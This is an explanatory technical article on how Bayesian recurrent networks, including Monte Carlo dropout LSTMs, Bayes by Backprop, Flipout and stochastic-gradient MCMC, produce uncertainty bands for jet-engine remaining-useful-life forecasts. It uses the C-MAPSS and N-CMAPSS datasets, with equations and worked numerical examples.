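# Bayesian uncertainty bands from recurrent networks as warnings of unreliable failure forecasts in maintenance

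## Forecasting when a machine will fail, and why the forecast carries a band

Predictive maintenance times a machine's repair by forecasting when it will fail. The forecast is based on readings from the machine's own sensors, which on a jet engine measure quantities such as temperature, pressure and shaft speed. Since at least 2008, engineers have trained recurrent neural networks, which process these readings in order, to estimate the time left before failure. A single estimate doesn't indicate how wrong it may be. Bayesian versions of these networks add an uncertainty band, an interval that should contain the true value with a stated probability. Maintenance planners would like to treat a wide band as a warning not to trust the forecast. Most of the relevant experiments use simulated aircraft engines.

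### When to repair

Corrective and preventive maintenance don't require forecasts. In corrective maintenance, the crew repairs a machine after a fault appears, which uses the whole life of every part but causes unplanned stoppages. In preventive maintenance, the crew follows a fixed timetable, which designers typically settle before the machine enters service, as Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou (2025) explain in *A comprehensive review and evaluation framework for data-driven prognostics*. A timetable prevents most unplanned stoppages, but the crew throws away parts that had life left in them, and the timetable goes out of date if operators run the machine differently from what the designers assumed. Predictive maintenance is an attempt to run each machine close to its own limit without crossing it, so its value depends on the forecasts.

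Forecasts err in two directions, and the costs are unequal. If the forecast is too short, a crew removes a part early and wastes some of its life. If it is too long, the repair comes late and the machine may fail in service. Robinson (2026), in *Remaining Useful Life Estimation for Aircraft Engines with Risk-Aware Prediction Intervals*, notes that aerospace maintainers generally prefer the early removal. The organisers of a 2008 forecasting competition built the same preference into a scoring rule that researchers still use. For an error of *d* cycles, where one cycle is one flight, the penalty is

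$$e^{d/10}-1 \ \text{ if the forecast is late}, \qquad e^{d/13}-1 \ \text{ if it is early.}$$

A forecast that is ten cycles late adds 1.7 points to the penalty, and one that is ten cycles early adds 1.2. At fifty cycles, the penalties are 147 and 46. Because the penalty grows exponentially, a few very late forecasts can outweigh many good ones. Under this kind of scoring, identifying those few beforehand might help a planner more than a modest improvement in average accuracy.

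### Engines that fail on a computer

Remaining useful life (RUL) is the time or number of operating cycles left before a machine or part fails. To learn how sensor readings relate to RUL, a network needs run-to-failure records, each holding one machine's sensor data from the start of monitoring until it fails. Operators have plenty of sensor data but few such records. *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) explains that safety-critical machines rarely fail, preventive maintenance keeps most of them from failing, and manufacturers worry about the legal consequences of publishing the failures they do have. Machines in service also often lack the right instruments, according to Ramasso and Saxena in *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets*.

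So researchers mostly work with simulated failures. Their usual source is C-MAPSS, the Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation. The name refers to both NASA's computer model of a large turbofan (the kind of jet engine that powers airliners) and the dataset NASA generated with it and released in 2008. In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, Saxena, Goebel and colleagues made each simulated engine lose airflow and efficiency at an exponential rate from a random starting condition. They ended the run when a health index, the smallest of several operating margins, reached zero. Each cycle adds a row of 21 sensor readings and three operating settings to the engine's record. The training records run to failure, while the test records stop earlier, and the task is to forecast the RUL at the last row of each test record.

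| Subset | Training engines | Test engines | Operating conditions | Fault types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| FD002 | 260 | 259 | 6 | 1 |
| FD003 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| FD004 | 249 | 248 | 6 | 2 |

C-MAPSS covers only six snapshots of standard cruise conditions, as Arias Chao and colleagues point out, and its faults start at times unrelated to how the engine has flown. A network trained on it can therefore learn how a fault grows but not when one will start.

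Their replacement, N-CMAPSS, runs the same engine model on flight conditions that a commercial jet recorded in service, through climb, cruise and descent. It holds 128 engines and seven failure modes, and wear can affect all five of the main rotating components. The onset of a fault now depends on how much energy has passed through a component. In one subset, an engine on long flights began to wear abnormally at cycle 19, and one on short flights at cycle 36. The records are also far denser, with one sample for each second of running time (*A stacked deep convolutional neural network to predict the remaining useful life*, 2021). Nine engines in that subset supply about 6.5 million rows, compared with some 20,600 for the hundred training engines of FD001.

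Only the flight conditions in N-CMAPSS are real. A formula still generates the wear, the noise in the engine sensor readings is artificial, and the engines wear out within about a hundred flights, whereas real ones last for thousands. Neither dataset can contain a fault that its designers did not program, which seriously limits their use for testing how a band behaves on something new.

### From a record to a training example

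Engineers cut each record into overlapping pieces with a sliding window. Suppose an engine fails at cycle 200 and 14 of its sensors carry useful information. A window covering cycles 71 to 100 gives a grid of 30 rows and 14 columns, labelled with the RUL at the last row, 100. Moving the window forward one cycle, to 72 through 101, lowers the label to 99. This one engine yields 171 examples, but they are far from independent because neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 rows. A dataset with millions of rows may therefore contain only a few different ways of failing.

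Window lengths vary. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of LSTMs (a gated type of recurrent network) for combat aircraft engines, used windows of 50 cycles on the FD001 dataset and 30 on FD004.

The labels usually need a further adjustment. A healthy engine at cycle 50 and the same engine at cycle 60 look much alike to the sensors, yet their true RULs differ by ten. Many researchers therefore cap the label:

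$$\text{label}_t = \min(125,\ F - t),$$

where *F* is the cycle of failure and *t* the current cycle. In the example above, the window that ends at cycle 50 gets the label 125 instead of 150. The label stays flat until 125 cycles remain and then falls by one with each flight. Robinson caps at 125 to concentrate the training on the period of wear. A less scientific motive was at work in 2008, when, as Ramasso and Saxena recount, one of the winning teams limited its highest forecasts to reduce the risk of penalties for lateness.

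*A stacked deep convolutional neural network* left its labels uncapped on the grounds that assuming a healthy period can bias the model. *A Comparative Study between Bayesian and Frequentist Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the cap's value differs from paper to paper, and that researchers often apply it to the test data too. Capping the test data makes both the forecasts and their bands look better than they are. If every healthy test engine has a "true" RUL of exactly 125, a network that has learned to output 125 with a narrow band will be right every time, and those easy cases will raise its average score.

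### Recurrent networks and LSTMs

A recurrent network takes in the rows of a window one at a time and carries a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the rows so far. In the notation of Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, with the function tanh to keep each entry of the state between −1 and 1, the update and the final forecast are

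$$\mathbf{h}_t = \tanh(\mathbf{x}_t\mathbf{W}_h + \mathbf{h}_{t-1}\mathbf{U}_h + \mathbf{b}_h), \qquad \hat{y} = \mathbf{h}_T\mathbf{W}_y + \mathbf{b}_y.$$

Here **x**ₜ is the row of readings at step *t*, **h**ₜ is the hidden state, *T* is the last step of the window, and the **W**, **U** and **b** terms are the weights that training adjusts. The network uses the same weights at every step, so it can handle sequences of different lengths.

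In a simplified network with one sensor and a single number as its state, suppose the previous state is 0.4, the new (rescaled) reading is 0.6, the input weight is 1, the state weight is 0.5 and the bias is −0.1. The sum is 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the new state is tanh(0.7), or about 0.60. If this was the last row, and the output weight is −100 with a bias of 130, the forecast is 130 − 100 × 0.60, or roughly 70 cycles.

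Simple recurrent networks have trouble with long histories. During training, the correction for an error at the end of the window travels back through every step, and each step multiplies it by some factor. Ghojogh and Ghodsi (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, describe how factors slightly below one shrink the correction towards zero, while factors slightly above one make it grow very large. With a factor of 0.8, about 0.1 per cent of the correction is left after 30 steps. *Understanding LSTM* (2019) puts the practical reach of a standard recurrent network at five to ten steps, well short of a 30-cycle window.

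The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, gets round this with a separate memory cell **c**ₜ and gates that control what enters and leaves it:

$$\mathbf{i} = \mathrm{sigm}(\mathbf{x}_t\mathbf{W}_i + \mathbf{h}_{t-1}\mathbf{U}_i), \quad \mathbf{f} = \mathrm{sigm}(\mathbf{x}_t\mathbf{W}_f + \mathbf{h}_{t-1}\mathbf{U}_f),$$
$$\mathbf{o} = \mathrm{sigm}(\mathbf{x}_t\mathbf{W}_o + \mathbf{h}_{t-1}\mathbf{U}_o), \quad \mathbf{g} = \tanh(\mathbf{x}_t\mathbf{W}_g + \mathbf{h}_{t-1}\mathbf{U}_g),$$
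$$\mathbf{c}_t = \mathbf{f}\circ\mathbf{c}_{t-1} + \mathbf{i}\circ\mathbf{g}, \qquad \mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{o}\circ\tanh(\mathbf{c}_t).$$

The function sigm maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and the circle means entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate **f** controls how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate **i** controls how much of the new candidate **g** is added, and the output gate **o** controls how much of the result passes into the hidden state. With an old memory of 0.80, a forget gate at 0.95, an input gate at 0.10 and a candidate of 0.50, the new memory is 0.76 + 0.05 = 0.81. Such a cell can accumulate evidence of slow wear over many flights. Each step along this path multiplies a signal by the forget gate's value, so a gate at 0.99 preserves about 74% of the signal over thirty steps.

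Salinas-Camus and colleagues found that LSTMs were the most common model in the studies they reviewed, and that a significant share of the machine-learning studies reported no uncertainty.

### Why forecasts miss

Some forecast error remains however well engineers train the network. N-CMAPSS draws the speed of each engine's abnormal wear at random and adds random disturbances, so two engines with nearly identical readings can fail several flights apart. Real engines also vary in manufacture and use, and their sensors are imprecise. The resulting spread of outcomes, which remains even with the model and its inputs fixed, is called data noise or aleatoric uncertainty. In *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics*, Basora, Viens and colleagues (2023) stress that engineers can describe this noise but not eliminate it, and that its size changes over a machine's life.

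Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, comes from not knowing the right weights. Many settings of the weights may fit the training engines about equally well but give different forecasts for an engine unlike any of them. More training records would narrow these differences, but Basora and colleagues concede that it is hard in practice to collect enough to cover all the conditions that lead to failure.

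A planner has reason to care whether data noise or model uncertainty has widened a band. If the cause is mostly data noise, the forecast may be about as good as those sensors allow, and the sensible response is a safety margin. A band widened mainly by model uncertainty means the network was trained on little relevant data, so an inspection may be more useful than any margin.

### Two questions to ask of a band

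Suppose a network forecasts an RUL of 60 cycles with an 80% band from 48 to 72. If its bands are reliable, about eight in ten should contain the true RUL. Researchers need many engines to check this. Coverage is the share of bands that contain the true value. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that 80% bands cover about 80% of cases and 50% bands about half. Sharpness is how narrow the bands are, whether or not they are right. It needs separate attention because widening the bands raises coverage. With labels capped at 125 cycles, a band from 0 to 125 always contains the label but is useless. In *Rethinking RUL Prediction*, Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou tested an LSTM whose 95% bands had 98% coverage on FD001, and they cautioned that the bands were wide.

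Here are ten invented engines with two sets of 80% bands around the same forecasts. One set extends 12 cycles either side of each forecast (the equal bands), and the other changes in width from engine to engine (the varying bands).

| Engine | Forecast | True RUL | Equal band | Varying band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 108 | 98–122 | 103–117 |
| 2 | 95 | 98 | 83–107 | 88–102 |
| 3 | 90 | 86 | 78–102 | 83–97 |
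| 4 | 82 | 87 | 70–94 | 75–89 |
| 5 | 75 | 70 | 63–87 | 68–82 |
| 6 | 66 | 72 | 54–78 | 59–73 |
| 7 | 58 | 51 | 46–70 | 52–64 (miss) |
| 8 | 45 | 53 | 33–57 | 39–51 (miss) |
| 9 | 60 | 35 | 48–72 (miss) | 30–90 |
| 10 | 55 | 20 | 43–67 (miss) | 19–91 |

Both sets cover eight engines of ten, exactly as stated, and both have an average width of 24 cycles. On coverage and sharpness they are indistinguishable. (Ten engines are too few for a real verdict, since a perfectly calibrated 80% band would catch six or fewer of ten about one time in eight.)

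A planner needs bands that are right on average and wide on the forecasts that are wrong. The equal bands are right on average, but they are just as narrow for engines 9 and 10, which will fail 25 and 35 cycles sooner than forecast, as for the other engines. With the varying bands, even a crude rule such as "inspect any engine whose band is wider than 40 cycles" picks out only those two engines. The varying bands miss twice, by one cycle and two cycles. Robinson reports that many maintenance systems still rely on fixed margins, which amount to equal bands.

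Published results often show only whether the bands are right on average. Sharma (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines*, reports 95% bands that covered between 93.5% and 95.2% of true values on C-MAPSS. That is good calibration at the 95% level, but it would be equally good if the widest bands belonged to the most accurate forecasts.

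Robinson broke coverage down further, by remaining life, for a non-recurrent model: boosted decision trees with band widths adjusted to errors on held-out engines. On FD002, the 90% bands covered 91% of test engines overall, but they covered all of those with 60 to 80 cycles left and only 77% of those with 20 to 40 cycles left. The bands were too narrow near the end of life, when a planner has the least time to correct a bad forecast, and the overall figure did not show this because extra coverage in mid-life made up for it.

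## How a recurrent network is made Bayesian and produces a band

Robinson set the width of each band from a finished model's errors on held-out engines. In a Bayesian recurrent network, many settings of the weights can fit the training engines, and much of the band's width comes from how much their forecasts for a new engine differ.

### Averaging over plausible networks

Write **ω** for all the weights together and *D* for the training data, that is, the windows of sensor readings with their RUL labels. Bayesian inference begins with a prior, *p*(**ω**), a probability distribution over the weights that the engineer chooses before training. Gal and Ghahramani use a normal distribution centred on zero, so large weights start out improbable. The likelihood, *p*(*D*|**ω**), is the probability of the training labels if **ω** were the right weights. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two and rescales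 the product to give the posterior:

$$p(\boldsymbol\omega|D) = \frac{p(D|\boldsymbol\omega)\,p(\boldsymbol\omega)}{p(D)}.$$

The forecast for a new window *x*\* is the average of what every setting of the weights would forecast, with the posterior as the weighting:

$$p(y^*|x^*,D) = \int p(y^*|x^*,\boldsymbol\omega)\,p(\boldsymbol\omega|D)\,d\boldsymbol\omega.$$

Suppose only three settings were possible, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they forecast 60, 64 and 40 cycles for an engine. The combined forecast is 57.2 cycles with a standard deviation of 8.8. Most of that spread comes from the third setting, which the training data make unlikely but do not rule out.

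A real network has too many possible weight settings to list. An LSTM with 14 sensors and 64 hidden units has about 20,000 weights, and the denominator *p*(*D*) is an integral over all of them. Trying just ten values for each weight would take 10 to the power of 20,000 runs through the training data. The posterior can't be derived algebraically either. *Variational LSTM with Augmented Inputs* (Sapkota, Li and Li, 2026) explains that the output depends on the weights in such a nonlinear way that the prior and likelihood don't combine into any distribution with a known formula. Every practical method therefore approximates the posterior, and the width of the band depends partly on the approximation.

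The integral is also limited to the weights of one network design. In *Navigating Uncertainties in Machine Learning for Structural Dynamics*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2024) count the choice of design, such as the number of layers, as another source of model uncertainty. A band from a single Bayesian LSTM does not include uncertainty about the design.

### Fit to the data against distance from the prior

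Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution *q*(**ω**) and adjusts *q* until it is as close as possible. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. At first sight this is circular, since the target is the very posterior that nobody can compute. Substituting Bayes' theorem gets round the problem. With E for an average over *q*,

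$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\boldsymbol\omega|D)\big) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(\boldsymbol\omega) - \log p(D|\boldsymbol\omega) - \log p(\boldsymbol\omega)\big] + \log p(D)$$
$$= \log p(D) - \Big\{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(D|\boldsymbol\omega)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\boldsymbol\omega)\big)\Big\}.$$

The intractable term, log *p*(*D*), doesn't depend on *q*, so training only has to maximise the part in braces, which is the fit to the data minus the divergence from the prior.

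If a single weight has a standard normal prior and *q* is normal with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the divergence is ½(*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − ln *σ*²). For a mean of 0.5, it is 1.93 when *σ* is 0.1 and 0.44 when *σ* is 0.5, so the prior term penalises the wider distribution less. But where changing the weight makes the forecasts worse, a wider distribution fits the data less well, and training finds the *σ* that balances the two effects. A weight that hardly affects the training forecasts therefore keeps a wide distribution.

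The fit term adds up one contribution per training example, while the divergence counts once, so more data make *q* narrower. This is desirable if the examples are independent. Sapkota and colleagues could reasonably assume they were, because they trained on separately simulated earthquakes and windstorms acting on buildings and other structures. The 171 overlapping windows from one engine are not independent, so the objective counts that engine's evidence many times over and *q* understates the uncertainty in the weights.

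The direction of the divergence also biases the bands towards being narrow. Because the divergence averages over *q*, it penalises *q* heavily for covering weights that the posterior rules out, but hardly at all for missing weights that the posterior allows. *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals, 2017) notes that variational methods typically underestimate the posterior's uncertainty for this reason. The band may therefore be too narrow to warn a planner of a bad forecast.

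### Dropout with one mask per window

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step, the program switches off randomly chosen units so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout it stays on, and the program runs the same window through the network many times with different units switched off.

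Gal and Ghahramani derived a version for recurrent networks from the variational objective. Their *q* treats each row **w**ₖ of a weight matrix as a mixture:

$$q(\mathbf{w}_k) = p\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0},\sigma^2 I) + (1-p)\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{m}_k,\sigma^2 I).$$

The variance σ² is tiny, so a row is practically zero with probability *p* and practically equal to its trained value **m**ₖ otherwise. A row holds all the connections leading out of one unit, so a zero row is a unit switched off. With this choice of *q*, the divergence from the prior reduces approximately to weight decay, an ordinary penalty on large weights. If the noise in the labels is normal with a constant variance, the fit term reduces to the squared error. What remains is the objective that engineers already use when they train with dropout and weight decay, so an existing training program needs little change. (Critics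 dispute that this makes dropout Bayesian, partly because engineers don't tune *p* to the training data, as *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) points out.)

Recurrent networks need extra care with the masks, the lists of zeros and ones that determine which units are off. Earlier researchers drew a new mask at every time step. They applied no dropout to the connections that carry the hidden state forward, because noise there built up over a long sequence and drowned out the signal.

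If each unit has a 25% chance of being off at each step, a signal that one unit of a simple recurrent network passes to itself has a probability of 0.75³⁰, or about one in 5,600, of surviving 30 steps. In an LSTM, the damage is less direct because the mask applies to the hidden state that the gates read, not to the memory cell. However, the gates then receive a different set of inputs at every step. If missing inputs lower a forget gate from 0.99 to 0.80 at eight of the 30 steps, only 13% of a stored value remains, instead of 74%.

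Gal and Ghahramani draw one mask for the sensor inputs and one for the hidden state, and hold both for the whole window:

$$\mathbf{h}_t = \tanh\big((\mathbf{x}_t\circ\mathbf{z}_x)\mathbf{W}_h + (\mathbf{h}_{t-1}\circ\mathbf{z}_h)\mathbf{U}_h + \mathbf{b}_h\big).$$

The masks **z**ₓ and **z**ₕ have no subscript *t* because they stay the same at every step. With the same 25% chance of being dropped, about three quarters of the units now stay active from the first row to the last, and training can adapt the rest of the network to the missing ones. The Bayesian argument also requires fixed masks, because a draw from *q* is one complete set of weights and a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step. A new mask at each step would change the network from step to step, which is not a draw from any posterior over networks.

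The way masks are applied to an LSTM is still partly arbitrary. The engineer can write its four gates with four separate weight matrices, each with its own mask, or with one large matrix and a shared mask. The two networks are identical without dropout, but with it they give different versions of *q*. In Gal and Ghahramani's tests on English text, networks with separate masks predicted words slightly better, but the medium-sized one trained at 2,700 words a second, compared with 4,700 with a shared mask.

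Those tests measured how well the networks predicted words and film ratings. The original paper left the quality of its LSTMs' uncertainty to future research, so it supports shared masks with theory and accuracy results but gives no evidence about bands.

To get a band, the program repeats the forecast with a new pair of masks each time. During training, the thinned networks all had to fit the same engines, so they should roughly agree on an engine of a familiar kind. Nothing forced them to agree on an unfamiliar one. Sun, Paiva and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Detection and Identification Using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied the method to chemical plants, flagging a fault when a reading fell too far outside the forecast distribution. From *N* passes with outputs *ŷ*ᵢ, they compute

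$$\mathrm{sd} = \sqrt{\tau^{-1} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{y}_i^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{y}_i\Big)^2}.$$

The term τ⁻¹ widens the band to allow for data noise. It has the same value for every input, so any difference in width between two engines' bands must come from the masks.

### A mean and a width for every weight

With dropout, a weight's uncertainty is proportional to its size. When *p* is 0.25, a weight has a standard deviation of about 43% of its trained value, however precisely the data determine it. Bayes by Backprop instead gives each weight its own normal distribution, with a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ* that training adjusts separately, so there are two numbers to learn for every weight instead of one.

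Fortunato and colleagues adapted the method to recurrent networks. For each minibatch, a small group of training sequences that the program processes together, their algorithm draws a random number *ε* from a standard normal distribution for every weight and sets the weight to

$$\theta = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon.$$

It then runs the network forwards over the sequences and sends the errors back through the steps as usual, which gives a gradient *g* for each weight. It updates the weight's mean using *g* and its width *σ* using *g* times *ε*, each with a correction from the divergence term. Near a good setting, moving the weight in either direction raises the error, so *g* tends to have the same sign as *ε*, and fitting the data shrinks *σ*. The divergence term pushes *σ* back up towards its prior value.

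In the one-sensor network of the previous section, the state weight was 0.5 and the forecast was roughly 70 cycles. If that weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, a draw of *ε* = 1.2 makes the weight 0.62 and the forecast 66.6 cycles, while *ε* = −1.2 makes the weight 0.38 and the forecast 72.7 cycles. These changes come from a single step. Over a full window, the same draw applies at every step, and its effects can accumulate.

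As with dropout, the weights must therefore stay the same throughout the sequence. The network has only one set of weights to penalise, so the divergence counts only once, however many steps the network takes. Fortunato and colleagues spread it evenly over the minibatches. The 20,600 training rows of FD001 yield about 17,700 windows of 30 cycles, or 177 minibatches of 100, so each minibatch would carry 1/177 of the penalty. Applying the full penalty to every minibatch would overstate the prior 177-fold and leave the weights far too uncertain.

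Their other contribution, posterior sharpening, makes training less noisy. The algorithm first draws a provisional set of weights **φ** from the usual normal distributions. It then computes **g**, the gradient of the error at **φ** on the current minibatch, and draws the final weights from a narrow normal distribution around a corrected value:

$$\boldsymbol\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(\boldsymbol\varphi - \boldsymbol\eta\circ\mathbf{g},\ \sigma_0^2 I).$$

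Training also learns the step sizes **η**, one for each weight. In effect, the program moves each draw a small step towards fitting the minibatch before using it. An extra divergence term in the loss penalises this correction, so sharpening lowers the loss only when it improves the fit by more than the penalty.

The correction needs the right answers as well as the inputs. These are available when scoring a language model, because the next word is already in the text. The RUL of an engine in service is unknown, so a maintenance forecast has to use the unsharpened distribution of **φ**. Sharpening can help to train such a network, but it can't adapt the band to the engine being forecast.

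### Noise that stays the same along the sequence

In its simple form, Bayes by Backprop saves computation by using one random draw of the weights for all the sequences in a minibatch. The draw pushes all their gradients the same way, so enlarging the minibatch does little to average out the noise from that draw.

Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, solved this for networks that use each weight once per example. Each unit receives a weighted sum of its inputs, and if the weights are independent and normal, that sum is normal too:

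$$z_j \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\sum_i x_i\mu_{ij},\ \sum_i x_i^2\sigma_{ij}^2\Big).$$

The program can therefore draw the sum directly, separately for each example, without drawing the weights. The noise is then independent between examples, so it averages out as the minibatch grows.

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, but drawing a new sum at each step amounts to drawing new weights each time. For example, suppose a unit adds up one weighted reading over 30 steps, with every reading at 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on the weight. Because the same weight is used throughout, any error in it repeats at every step, and the total has a standard deviation of 30 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 1.8. If the draws were independent, the errors would largely cancel and the standard deviation would be only 0.33, so the shortcut would understate the uncertainty more than fivefold. The formula also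 fails after the first step, because the hidden state already depends on the recurrent weights that multiply it next, and their product is no longer normal.

Flipout, by Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, avoids both difficulties. The program draws one base perturbation ΔW for the whole minibatch and gives each example *n* its own version by flipping signs at random:

$$\mathbf{W}_n = \mathbf{M} + \Delta\mathbf{W}\circ(\mathbf{r}_n\mathbf{s}_n^{\top}),$$

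where **M** holds the mean weights and the entries of **r**ₙ and **s**ₙ are +1 or −1. A weight that is 0.03 above its mean for one engine may be 0.03 below it for another. *PUREPath* (2024), a study that trained a network with Flipout to analyse the cosmic microwave background, lists the two conditions: the perturbations of different weights must be independent, and their distribution must be symmetric around zero. Both hold for the normal distributions in Bayes by Backprop. Flipout perturbs actual weights, not sums, so each engine's window passes through one consistent network as long as its signs stay the same from step to step. Wen and colleagues found that the noise variance in the gradients fell in proportion to the size of the minibatch for recurrent networks too.

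### Sampling from the posterior

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) doesn't force the posterior into a simple shape. It wanders through the possible weights so that, in the long run, it spends time in each region in proportion to the posterior probability there. Classical versions use the whole training set at every step, which is too slow for large datasets. Gan, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks for Language Modeling*, used a stochastic-gradient version that works with minibatches. Its simplest update is ordinary training plus noise:

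$$\boldsymbol\theta_t = \boldsymbol\theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\tilde{\mathbf{f}}_{t-1} + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\boldsymbol\xi_t.$$

Here **f̃** is the gradient estimated from a minibatch, *η* the step size and **ξ** a fresh standard normal draw. The last term keeps the weights moving instead of letting them settle at a single good setting, and the program saves a copy of them from time to time. On the text of *War and Peace*, Gan and colleagues trained for 20 epochs (full passes through the training data), discarded the first four and saved the weights every half epoch, which gave 32 networks. They averaged the results of all 32 to make a forecast.

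The guarantees hold in the limit of long runs and shrinking steps. Gan and colleagues point out that the error surface of a recurrent network often has sharp curves and saddle points, which slow the wandering down, and they rescale the steps to compensate. If the chain explores only a small region before training ends, the saved networks will resemble one another and the band will be too narrow. (Stein variational gradient descent, a relative of both families, moves a whole set of networks towards the posterior at once.)

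### Adding the noise in the data

All these methods deal with uncertainty about the weights, but the band also has to include data noise. A constant allowance like that of Sun and colleagues can't reflect noise that changes over a machine's life. The alternative is to give the network a second output, so that for each window it produces a forecast *μ* and a variance *s*². Training then minimises the negative logarithm of a normal density, which apart from a constant is

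$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log s^2.$$

If a forecast is 10 cycles out, the loss is 3.6 when *s* is 5, 2.8 when *s* is 10 and 3.1 when *s* is 20. The loss is lowest when *s* equals the size of the error. The network learns from the errors where the labels are hard to predict, so no one has to label the noise. Kendall and Gal (2017) explain in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* that learning *s* also makes the loss less sensitive to noisy data, since a large *s*² shrinks the penalty for a miss. However, capped labels distort the variance, because the labels of healthy engines hardly vary and the network learns a very small variance for them.

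*Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) explains that a variance-output network with a single set of weights captures noise in the data but not uncertainty about the weights. Kendall and Gal combined the variance output with approximate Bayesian inference in one network, so that each pass *k* yields a mean *μ*ₖ and a variance *s*ₖ².

The two kinds of uncertainty then add up exactly. For a variable with mean *μ*ₖ and variance *s*ₖ², the average of its square is *s*ₖ² + *μ*ₖ². Averaging this over *K* passes and subtracting the square of the overall mean *μ̄* gives the total variance:

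$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (s_k^2+\mu_k^2) - \bar\mu^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mu_k^2 - \bar\mu^2}_{\text{variance of the means}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k s_k^2}_{\text{mean of the variances}}$$

The variance of the means is the model uncertainty, and the mean of the variances is the data noise. Here are four passes for one engine, in cycles:

| Pass | Mean | Squared distance from 40 | Standard deviation | Variance |
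|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 4 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 42 | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 35 | 25 | 7 | 49 |
| 4 | 45 | 25 | 6 | 36 |
| Average | 40 | 14.5 | | 36.5 |

The forecast is 40 cycles. Model uncertainty contributes 14.5 to the variance and data noise 36.5, for a total of 51. The standard deviation is the square root of 51, about 7.1, and 1.96 times that is 14, so the 95% band runs from about 26 to 54 cycles. Plain Monte Carlo dropout uses only the spread of the four means, which would give a band from about 33 to 47 cycles, about half as wide.

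Suppose that the four passes for another engine give means of 25, 55, 32 and 48, with the same standard deviations as before. The forecast is again 40 and the data noise again 36.5, but the model uncertainty is 144.5, and the band stretches from about 14 to 66. Model uncertainty now makes up 80% of the variance, compared with 28% for the first engine. From the widths alone, a planner can tell only that the second forecast is less certain. The split also suggests why, which can help the planner decide whether to add a margin or send an inspector.

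Multiplying the standard deviation by 1.96 treats the combined forecast as a single normal distribution, although it is a mixture of several. The difference is small if the passes give similar forecasts. If half of them forecast 20 cycles and the other half 80, the single distribution peaks at 50, which no pass forecasts. Taking percentiles of random draws from the mixture avoids this approximation but requires more passes. With either method, the lower limit can fall below zero near the end of life because every normal distribution in the mixture extends below zero. The program then has to cut the band off at zero.

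### The procedure and its cost

For an LSTM with Monte Carlo dropout and a variance output, the steps are as follows.

1. Cut the run-to-failure records into windows and label each with its RUL, as for an ordinary network.
2. Give the LSTM two outputs, a forecast and a variance.
3. For each training window, draw one mask for the sensor inputs and one for the hidden state, and hold both from the first row to the last.
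4. Compute the loss with the variance in it, add weight decay and adjust the weights. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new masks until the error on held-out engines stops falling.
5. For an engine in service, run its latest window through the network with a new pair of masks, and record the mean and the variance.
6. Repeat step 5 *K* times.
7. Average the means to get the forecast. Add the variance of the means to the mean of the variances, take the square root, and go 1.96 times that distance either side for a 95% band.

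With Bayes by Backprop, random draws of the weights take the place of the masks. With stochastic-gradient MCMC, each pass uses a different saved network. (The last step also works for a deep ensemble of separately trained networks.) The methods differ in how much they have to store, shown here for the LSTM with 20,000 weights:

| Method | What changes between passes | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
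| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are off | 20,000 |
| Bayes by Backprop | The value of every weight | 40,000 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | Which saved network runs | 640,000 for 32 networks |

There is no standard value for *K*. Gal and Ghahramani used 10 passes for film reviews and 1,000 for their main language test. If the forecasts are roughly normal, the chance error in their measured standard deviation is about 24% with 10 passes, 7% with 100 and 2% with 1,000. This error can decide whether an engine is inspected under a rule such as "inspect any engine whose band is wider than 40 cycles". With 10 passes and little data noise, a band that should be 40 cycles wide will often come out at 30 or 50.

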